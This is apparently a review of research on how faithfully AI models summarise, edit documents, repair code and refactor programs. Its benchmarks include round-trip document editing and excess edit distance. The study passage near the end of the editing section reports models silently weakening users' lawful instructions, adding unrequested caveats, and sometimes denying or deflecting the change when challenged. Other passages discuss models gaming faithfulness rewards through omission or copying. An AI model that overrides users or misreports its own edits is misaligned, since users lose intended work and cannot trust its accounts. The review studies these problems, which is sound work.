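These results show that FaithLens judges existing text well. They don't show that it would work well as a reward, because training would push a summariser towards whatever FaithLens wrongly accepts. Its lowest score, 79.0, was on claims from XSum, where summaries reword the article heavily. GPT-5.2 also scored lowest there, with 72.7. If many of FaithLens's mistakes on XSum are rejections of correct paraphrases, training a summariser on its verdicts would favour copying over rewording.

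### Copying and omission

The main objection to all these training signals is that a model can satisfy them by including fewer claims or by copying from the document. A summary of the trial consisting only of "Total sleep did not change" would earn a perfect score, because its one claim is supported. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to score higher for faithfulness.

Two further measures can detect these shortcuts. Coverage is the share of the document's important facts that the summary includes. Abstraction is how much the summary rewords the document, and one way to measure it is to count the pairs of neighbouring words in the summary that do not occur in the document. "Total sleep did not change" has no new pairs, while "Overall, they slept no longer" has the same meaning but four new pairs.

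TrueBrief's results suggest that the models did not become more faithful simply by leaving more out. After DPO, completeness was higher than in the untrained model at three of the four sizes and almost unchanged at the fourth. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it fell only at 3 billion parameters, from 3.52 to 3.43.

However, GPT-4o judged completeness against a reference summary, not the whole document. If the reference leaves out the headaches, a summary that also leaves them out is not marked down. DPO also started from complete reference summaries, so the preferred answer in each pair was never very short. A reward based only on an entailment check would not have this protection against very short summaries, and the TrueBrief results do not show how it would perform.

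Huang and colleagues' main results include no measure of coverage, though the reasons missing from the summary of Pam's chat suggest that one would be useful. Their third score, BARTScore, gives indirect evidence. They describe it as measuring how easily another model could reproduce the document from the summary, so it should fall if a summary omits more. After unlikelihood training, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from −3.14 to −3.20 on chats and rose slightly on the two sets of news articles. These results show no general increase in omissions, but Huang and colleagues distrust the score because their training deliberately lowers the probability of certain words.

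Neither study's main results measure abstraction, so they don't show whether the retrained models copy more from the document. Lakara and colleagues report how many words and phrases the summaries share with the reference summaries, but a model could score well on that whether it copies or rewords the document.

Some copying may even be desirable, because a sentence copied whole keeps its tense and scope. Many of the errors that Peters and Chin-Yee found came from rewording, when "was" became "is" or a particular group of patients became patients in general. But a copied sentence can still mislead if the summary omits a qualification that followed it in the document, and a summary made of copied sentences may be hard for a non-specialist to follow.

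Lakara and colleagues try to prevent omission by rescaling completeness to a maximum of 1 and averaging it with faithfulness. A high score for one can then make up for a low score for the other. A fully faithful summary that scores 0.5 for completeness gets 0.75, and so does one that scores 0.75 for both, even though a quarter of its statements lack support. For medical or legal documents, a developer could instead set a minimum faithfulness score and compare completeness only among the summaries that meet it.

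## Editing prose and documents: unrequested changes of meaning

Unlike a summary, an edited draft replaces the original and goes out under the writer's name. If a model changes a claim while fixing the spelling, readers will attribute the new claim to the writer.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Researchers who work on grammar correction distinguish two ways of correcting a sentence. A minimal edit fixes errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation and otherwise keeps the writer's wording. A fluency edit may also rephrase the sentence so that it reads more naturally. Here is an invented learner's sentence corrected both ways:

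| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Draft | Last week I have visited my aunt who live in Leeds, and she teached me to bake bread. |
| Minimal edit | Last week I visited my aunt who lives in Leeds, and she taught me to bake bread. |
| Fluency edit | Last week I visited my aunt in Leeds, who taught me how to bake bread. |

The fluency edit is smoother, but it no longer says that the aunt lives in Leeds. She might have been on holiday there.

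Language models are good at fluency edits and often make them when asked for minimal edits. Researchers call this overcorrection. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes models that swap in synonyms and rephrase clauses in sentences that were already correct. It partly attributes this to requests such as "Correct the grammatical errors", which state a goal without saying which changes are allowed.

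Tests of minimal editing usually penalise overcorrection more heavily than missed errors. According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), this is because the field regards a wrong change as worse than an error left alone. The usual score is

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the model's changes that match the reference correction, and R (recall) is the share of the reference's changes that the model made.

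The draft about the aunt has three errors. A model that fixes one error and changes nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so it scores 0.71. A model that fixes all three but makes three other changes scores 0.56. If precision and recall counted equally, the second model would score higher, at 0.67 against 0.50. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the text reads badly, because the model may have fixed every error and lost points for its other changes.

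Asking a model to undo its own overcorrections may not help. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) showed a model an overcorrected sentence next to a more cautious correction, with the changes marked, and asked for a version that avoided the faults of both, but overall performance fell.

Other remedies have worked better. Researchers have fine-tuned models on carefully prepared minimal corrections, and putting several sentences in one request unexpectedly improved results too. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has one model correct the same sentence several times and keeps only the changes that appear in enough of the versions. If all ten versions changed "live" to "lives" but only three changed "to bake" to "how to bake", a threshold of half would keep the first change and drop the second. However, voting can't remove a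 change the model makes every time.

### What three models did to 86 essays

Grammar tests mostly use single sentences, where an unneeded synonym does little harm. In a whole essay, many small changes can add up to a different argument.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

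The study tested five kinds of request. Some were broad, such as a general revision or an expansion of the existing ideas. Two were narrow, one asking only for necessary corrections and the other only for grammar fixes.

After a general revision, the models' essays had 40–60% fewer pronouns than the drafts and 57–90% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive (up 37–54%) and negative (up 24–38%).

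Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and rises as they differ more. The students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions were above 0.7.

Narrow requests barely helped. When the models had instructions to make only minimal edits, pronouns still fell by 31–56% and adjectives rose by 40–87%.

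Some of these edits changed the writer's argument. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The new sentence reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion.

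With the narrow requests, the models also received the expert's comments. These often concerned claims and evidence, so a model might reasonably have treated them as permission to change the content. This can't fully explain the changes, however, because the changes in emotional language were even larger when the researchers left the comments out.

The students' revisions also do not show how much editing is right, because rewriting takes effort and some students may have changed less than the expert wanted. So for a general revision, changing more than the students did is not necessarily a fault. The results for minimal and grammar edits are stronger evidence of unfaithful editing, because those requests ruled out most of the changes. All three models were small and fast, and newer versions have since been released, so the percentages may not apply to the best current models.

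### What embedding distances show

The researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted every essay as a point, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and nearly parallel, and ended in an area of the plot that contained no student's essay. Other embedding models and differently worded requests produced a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the models changed the essays more than the students did and made them more alike.

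The embedding plots are weaker evidence about meaning. Embeddings also respond to vocabulary, formality and length, so an essay can move a long way just by becoming more formal, even if its argument stays the same. "America is ready" and "America is not ready" differ by one word and may have very similar embeddings. The plots also reduce each embedding to two numbers, which loses some of the information. To find out whether an edit changed the argument, someone has to read both versions or ask a narrower question about them. The altered sentence about drawbacks and benefits shows that even a grammar edit can reverse a writer's reason, but the plots can't show how often this happens.

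### Whether the text still sounds like its writer

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked writers about their experience. They recruited 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 hardly used it or used it only for information or advice, and the others had it generate a large part of the essay.

These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, but they were about as satisfied with them. The share of essays that took no side was also 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without access. People who used the model only for advice gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote alone.

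The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would explain part of the difference in neutral essays.

Editing a model's draft by hand restores only some of the writer's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for occasions when personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants also wrote some pieces without help, and the researchers compared the texts using an embedding model trained to recognise authors.

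Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style, not just towards human writing in general. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' unassisted writing, and they resembled one another more than the unassisted texts did. Participants nevertheless thought the edited texts represented their style as well as their unassisted writing did.

This gap may arise because people overlook traces of the model's style, or because the embedding picks up habits that they don't consider part of their voice. In either case, researchers can't infer from a writer's approval that the style has survived, or from a low similarity score that the writer would object.

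### DELEGATE-52: editing a document and reversing the edit

People also hand models longer jobs, such as reorganising a set of accounts or converting a schedule to a new format, and may not check every line. Testing such work is expensive if an expert has to write the correct answer to every task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this by asking the model to make an edit and then reverse it. If the model makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original.

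The DELEGATE-52 test has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each contains a real document, usually a few thousand tokens long, and 5 to 10 pairs of editing instructions. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. Each edit happens in a new session, so the model can't look up the earlier version. The model also receives related documents that it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

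After k edits, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ),

where s is the starting document, ŝ is the version that comes back, and sim measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate program for each field to extract the content that matters. For recipes, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g does.

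Suppose a recipe has five ingredients, four steps and some tips, and that each item is simply right or wrong (the real scoring is more detailed). A model scales the recipe up to serve twelve people, then back down to serve four. The butter is now 800 g instead of 200 g, but everything else is correct. The score is 0.4 × ⅘ + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.92. If the next pair of edits also drops a step, the score after four edits is 0.4 × ⅘ + 0.4 × ¾ + 0.2 = 0.82.

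Laban and colleagues needed these specialised programs because general-purpose comparisons, using embeddings or AI graders, tended to give high scores to documents that looked similar but contained serious mistakes. Among pairs of documents of similar length, even GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores.

### How documents degrade

The researchers tested 19 models over 20 edits. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the models. The last column shows how many workflows had at least one pair of edits that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

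| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Workflows with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |

The last three, which were leading models at the time, lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% for all 19 models. Short tests can be misleading, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after 20.

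The average loss was 25%, but the amount varied between documents. In most rounds the strong models returned the document almost intact, then in a single round they lost 10 to 30 points or more. These sudden failures caused at least 80% of the total damage, so a user who finds the first few results perfect has little assurance that the next one will be.

Losses also slow down as edits accumulate. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of what it received in the first pair of edits. If every later pair had done the same, 56% would have been left after 20 edits, but 71.5% was. Perhaps the parts that are easiest to damage are lost first. The decline still continues, and GPT-5.4's score was below 60 after 100 edits.

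Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. The stronger models' errors are therefore harder to notice. In a ledger, for example, a few changed amounts are harder to spot than half the entries missing.

Models generally preserved code and other highly structured, repetitive documents better than recipes, fiction, financial statements and music notation. Python was the only field in which most models scored 98 or more after 20 edits, with 17 of the 19 returning programs essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in just 11 of the 52 fields. The Python results show that models can preserve a program's content, but they can still rewrite more of it than a repair needs.

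Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes. Damage was also greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

In a small additional trial, nine image-editing models did far worse than the text models. The best scored about 30 after 20 edits.

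### Whether tools would help

In the main test, the models wrote out each document in full and could therefore change any part of it. A person using a word processor can change one sentence without touching the rest, so Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With these tools, scores after 20 edits were an average of 6 points lower than without them, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

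In the Hacker News discussion of *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a commenter called simonw disputed this result, arguing that a model that reads a file and then writes a new one still has to reproduce the whole document. Many editing programs instead give the model commands to replace or insert specific text, but the test had no such commands. A model could have written code to do the same thing, but even GPT-5.4 relied on writing files for about half of its edits.

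The objection is valid up to a point. The test shows only that these particular tools didn't help, and other tools might. However, many of the tasks require reorganising the whole document, and a command that replaces one phrase is less useful for that.

*PatchWrite* (2026) tests this kind of targeted edit on scientific manuscripts. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus received a manuscript with numbered lines and a note describing one fault, and had to reply with a single command to replace certain lines. It produced a usable command in 75% of 192 attempts, and the rest resulted in no edit. Of the usable commands, 94% fixed the fault and 94% preserved the other content that the researchers checked. Limiting the edit to certain lines thus protects most of the document.

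*RevGuard* (2026) sets limits on each edit in advance. One language model turns the request into a "contract" stating what may change, another reviews the contract, and an ordinary program produces the final version. If the request is to change a paper's title, for example, the contract should rule out changes to the abstract. A contract that is too broad or too narrow can let unwanted changes through or block legitimate ones.

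Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, later published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, which measures how well content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. Microsoft adds that the test's simple set of tools doesn't represent commercial products, which can reduce errors with extra checks and specialised software, and that the results don't show AI to be useless for real work. The clarification withdraws none of the figures, and puts the loss for strong models at 19–34% over 20 edits, and at under 1% for Python.

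### Objections to the round-trip method

Translators have long known that checking a text by translating it there and back has weaknesses. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, cites the idiom "tit for tat", which can be translated badly and still return as perfect English because the return step can recover the original meaning. Round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings when researchers compared whole translation systems, but poorly for single sentences.

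DELEGATE-52 has the same weakness, because a model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. To see whether models took this shortcut, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 94% as carrying out the instruction at least partly, and about 17% as carrying out only part of it. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

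Low scores are more reliable evidence, because if a ledger entry is missing at the end, the model did lose it. But the score can't show whether the model lost it during the original edit or while reversing that edit, and most users would ask only for the original edit. Someone who requests ten edits without having them undone might therefore see less damage than the score after 20 edits, half of them reversals, suggests.

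The method also works only for edits that can be reversed exactly. To include some edits that would normally destroy information, Laban and colleagues have the model record what would be lost. When it reorders the sections of a report, for instance, it also saves a file listing their original order. But no instruction can reliably undo "improve the writing style", so DELEGATE-52 leaves out the kind of request that changed the students' essays so much.

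Even with these flaws, back-translation can help people decide what to check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested it on English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. When the researchers selected the riskiest 20% of passages for review, back-translation found 139 major errors, while a simpler score, based partly on how unusual the source text was, found 147. The researchers concluded that back-translation was useful as supporting evidence but not as the main check.

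### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the models released since the paper came out in April 2026. These newer models may well do better, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

Unlike a round-trip test, the later *WordInferBench* (2026) gives separate scores for making the requested change to a Word document and for preserving everything else. An output passes the preservation check only if the evaluator finds no difference in the other items it compares. Another later test, *DocOps* (2026), describes AI agents that made the requested edit but broke a document's formulas, styles or bookmarks, damage that a plain-text test would miss.

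The most recent evidence about changes of meaning comes mainly from drafting. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with 14% for Gemini 4 Neon, 12% for GPT-6.2 Sol and an average of 6% across all 13 non-Anthropic models. Rates were highest for legal requests.

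These figures show that a newer model isn't necessarily more faithful to what its user wants to say, but they don't measure how often the same models alter an existing text. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes made by the Claude models, their replies acknowledged in 75% of cases that they had substituted their own judgement. In another 20%, the replies deflected the question, denied the change or kept the added caveats. Asking helps only if the user has already noticed something wrong. When a model edits an existing document, software can mark every difference from the previous version so that the writer can reject unrequested changes.

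## Code repair and refactoring: measuring unnecessary changes

Before accepting a programmer's change to a shared program, a colleague usually reads a diff, which lists every line added or deleted. Most models kept Python programs intact in Laban and colleagues' test, but when models repair code, they often change far more lines than the repair needs.

### What passing tests leave out

A test checks a program's result only for the inputs someone chose. Suppose a function returns 0 for an empty list, but none of its tests use one. A model fixes a bug elsewhere in the function and also makes the function stop with an error when the list is empty. Every test passes, but a payroll program that relied on the 0 now crashes.

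Even a harmless rewrite takes time to check. The reviewer of a one-line fix mainly has to decide whether that line is now right, but if there are 60 new lines, they have to work out what each one does, whether other code relied on the old behaviour, and which line fixed the bug. Zhu and colleagues add that existing code often contains undocumented design choices, which a rewrite can discard. These problems matter a great deal for a program that a team has to maintain for years, but not much for a script that someone will run once.

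Most coding benchmarks report only how often the tests pass. An early exception was Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, who wrote 105 editing tasks by hand and introduced a measure called ExcessCode. It is the share of changed lines that no test runs, averaged over successful edits. GPT-4 scored 0.15 when it had detailed instructions, and nearly all the other models scored below 1. (These must be percentages, because one model scored 2.79.)

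The low scores are a poor measure of over-editing, because ExcessCode counts an unnecessary line as excess only if no test runs it. An unneeded check at the top of a function runs whenever a test calls the function, so it isn't counted.

### Excess edit distance

Zhu and colleagues solved this problem by creating bugs with a known minimal patch. They took 400 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests and reference solutions, and used a program to damage each solution in one or two places. The program might change `<` to `<=`, shift a list index by one, or replace `max` with `min`. They kept a task only if the damaged function failed its tests. Half of the minimal patches change a single token, and none affects more than two lines.

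Their main measure is the excess edit distance,

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where C is the damaged function, G is the correct one and M is the model's repair. To find d, count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, then divide by the number of tokens in the longer version.

Suppose a function has 50 tokens and one of them is wrong:

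| Repair | Tokens changed | Tokens in longer version | d | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal patch | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Slightly larger patch | 3 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Rewrite | 70 | 110 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The averages include only repairs that pass the tests, so a model can't score well by returning the broken function. The calculation also strips out comments, so a model could delete every comment without affecting its score.

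A second measure, added cognitive complexity, estimates how much harder the repaired code is to follow than the correct function. It is the repair's complexity score minus the correct function's. The score rises with every branch or loop, and rises more when one is nested inside another. This measure can reveal a short patch that makes the logic much more tangled.

To check the measures, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, it had the lower excess distance 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness to the existing code. It had the lower added complexity less often, at 73% and 69% respectively.

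One person also examined 100 working repairs with a high excess distance. Of these, 79 had unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Excess distance is therefore a good way to compare models, but a high score for one repair doesn't prove that the model over-edited.

### Differences between models

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table shows seven of these, all with reasoning turned on. The plain request was to fix the function, and the preservation instruction added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

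| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
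| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

Claude Opus 4.7 fixed most of the bugs with small patches. GPT-5.5 fixed almost as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had twice the excess. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but newer models do not always have a lower excess. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had an excess of 0.06, slightly lower than Opus 4.7's.

GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines when given a function with a one-line bug, but some other models inserted far fewer. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among those that passed the tests every time, the typical number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

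Reasoning does not reliably reduce unnecessary changes. On tasks that a model solved both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared but slightly raised it for Opus 4.7. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. Increasing model size does not reliably reduce the excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

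### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs from five leading models by what the models had added. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5 and could belong to several categories.

| Kind of over-edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | A function that needed one corrected condition also gains code for reading JSON and rejecting infinite values |
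| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Explicit dictionaries and loops replace a simple count of fruit |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | A log of processor use becomes one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | A plot gains average lines, a legend and a grid |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | A text-processing function gains a built-in list of common words in case the usual one is missing |

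The altered log is the most worrying example because the code still passed the tests, but another program that reads the log line by line could fail.

These 530 repairs are the most heavily edited 6% of the 8,195 that passed. The labels for all 8,195 imply that about a quarter had unneeded defensive checks and about a fifth changed outputs or side effects. The second figure is less certain because five AI models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on that category. GPT-5.5 also classified its own repairs. Excluding those from the 530 lowers the share with defensive checks to 53% and raises the share with rewritten data flow to 70%.

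Some simple bugs led to especially large rewrites. When the fault was a list slice that started or ended one place off, models fixed 87% of the functions, but with an average excess of 0.35. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a wrong boundary can look like a sign of wider problems, such as missing checks.

### Asking for a smaller change

The preservation instruction lowered the excess in all 50 settings. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the average added complexity fell by 26.6%. For a function of 110 tokens, about the average length here, the drop in excess means roughly 14 unneeded token changes instead of 21, if the length stays the same.

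The pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7% (2.3 percentage points before rounding) and improved in 40 of the 50 settings. This is probably because the code around each bug was already correct, so any extra change could break it.

The researchers also tried other instructions on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
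| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit gave the smallest patches, but four fewer of the 400 tasks were solved than with the request to keep as much code as possible. That shortfall is too small to mean much by itself, but a study of human mistakes found a larger one.

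### When strict limits cost correct answers

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 programs that seven people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. They paired failed attempts with the same person's later correct solution and discarded pairs that were less than 60% similar, since the person had probably started again. This left 567 pairs, and they used 356 of them as the final test.

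They defined the similarity of two programs as

c / (c + d + a),

where c is the number of lines in common, d the number deleted and a the number added. If a person fixes a 20-line program by replacing one line, the similarity is 19/21, or 0.90. If a model replaces four lines, it is 16/24, or 0.67. The preservation score is the model's similarity divided by the person's, here 0.74. A score above 1 means that the model kept more of the program than the person did.

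The researchers compared three prompts. One asked for a new solution without showing the failed attempt. A simple repair prompt told the model to change as few lines as possible and warned that it would lose points for every extra line. The third was a stricter version with more rules, which an automatic method had developed from the simple prompt. The results for GPT-5.1 with reasoning were:

| Similarity of failed attempt to human fix | Solved: new solution | Solved: simple repair prompt | Solved: strict prompt | Preservation: simple | Preservation: strict |
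|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 97% | 83% | 77% | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 97% | 91% | 91% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 98% | 86% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 0.9–1 | 93% | 95% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Overall, GPT-5.1 solved about 96% of the problems from scratch, 89% with the simple repair prompt and 84% with the strict one. These results seem to contradict those of Zhu and colleagues because the two studies compared different things. Zhu and colleagues added a mild preservation instruction to a plain request. Stoica and colleagues didn't test a plain request to fix the program, since even their simple prompt penalised extra changes. Their results therefore show the effect of making an already strict instruction stricter, not the effect of asking a model to preserve code.

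The bugs also differed in size. Zhu and colleagues' functions were correct except for a few tokens, so a tiny patch always existed. A failed contest entry may use a method that is too slow or overlooks a whole class of inputs, and its writer may have had to replace much of it. In such cases, a strict limit on edits can steer the model away from the right answer. Codeforces problems have also been public for years, so models may have seen solutions in training, which would make writing a new program unusually easy.

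Bug size can't fully explain the results, though. With the strict prompt, the model solved 5 percentage points fewer of the problems with the smallest human fixes, but the prompt made no difference in the 0.7–0.8 group. Stoica and colleagues suggest that its many rules may distract the model from the bug. The prompt may also have suited GPT-5.1 less well because the automatic method tuned it using GPT-5-nano.

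They propose requiring minimal edits only when the necessary change is small, but users often don't know in advance how large it will be. Asking the model to find the bug first may help, since that instruction produced the highest pass rate on Qwen3-14B and still reduced unnecessary changes by more than half.

### Counting necessary and unnecessary edits

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working programs, but gives separate scores for fixing the bugs and for leaving other lines alone. Recall is the share of bugs that the model fixes. To check one bug, the researchers put the model's edit for it into an otherwise correct program and run the tests. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that were necessary for the fixes. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both by changing ten lines, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The published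 scores are slightly more lenient, because they accept one or two extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them.

The harder of its two test sets has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, some in files from real software projects. All models were told to make minimal edits.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
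| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 ranks well above Opus 4.7 on test results alone, but it made many more unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues also found Opus 4.7 more restrained using a different measure, which makes the difference more believable. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones, which neither study includes.

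The other test set has 5,751 programs with only single-line bugs. No model's precision exceeded 72%, but this understates their precision in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the easiest quarter of the programs. On a sample of 500 programs from before the easy ones were removed, omitting the instruction to make minimal edits lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's to below 20%.

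Letting models try again did not make their edits more precise. The researchers gave them up to three attempts and in some cases showed them the tests and error messages. The models fixed more bugs, but often by rewriting more code. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision with this feedback.

Developers with more than five years of Python experience also rated how targeted the patches were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the precision scores. The researchers found that 1.9% of working patches with imperfect precision had fixed real bugs in the supposedly correct reference programs.

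In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models rejected some programs that an audit had labelled correct, and proposed fixes. When a fix and the existing program gave different results for a valid input, the fix usually gave the result that the written requirements called for, so the label had been wrong. But among programs that still counted as correct after this check, 28.9% of the fixes failed a test or did not run. The sample was small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. An unrequested change to code that seems to work can therefore expose a hidden bug or create a new one, so a reviewer has to check it.

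### Refactoring without changing behaviour

Refactoring means restructuring code to make it clearer, simpler or faster without changing what it does. For example, a programmer might split a long function into three short ones. A large diff is often what the user wants, so excess edit distance is the wrong measure. A faithful refactoring can change every line as long as the program behaves the same way.

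*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) defines "the same way". Other code that uses the program must run unmodified with either version and get the same return values, printed output, errors and visible changes to stored data. One faulty refactoring in the study changed a program's output from 10 to 20. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) also includes timing, although a request to make a program faster permits some change in timing.

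Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, tested how often models meet this standard. They asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 Python programs, and told them to return the program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. They then used differential fuzzing, which works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 or 2,000 varied inputs that the program should accept.
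2. Run both the old and the new version on each input.
3. Count the refactoring as unfaithful if even one pair of outputs differs.

Of the 3,538 refactorings that could be compared, 26% changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Refactorings meant to simplify code changed behaviour about as often as those meant to speed it up. The programs' existing tests missed 22% of the faulty refactorings, so about 6% of all the refactorings changed what the program did and still passed every test.

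More tests did not necessarily catch more errors. Programs in one collection had about 21 tests each and those in another had only three, but the tests in both collections missed about 22% of the faulty refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests checked much the same thing.

The researchers excluded another 830 refactorings that would not compile or took too long to run, so the models' overall failure rate may have been higher. But all six models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

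*From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o. It reports that 8 in 10 refactorings passed all their tests in each of ten runs, and takes this to confirm that most preserved the program's behaviour. That is reasonable for most of them, but Dristi and Dwyer's results suggest that a few that passed had changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests did not cover.

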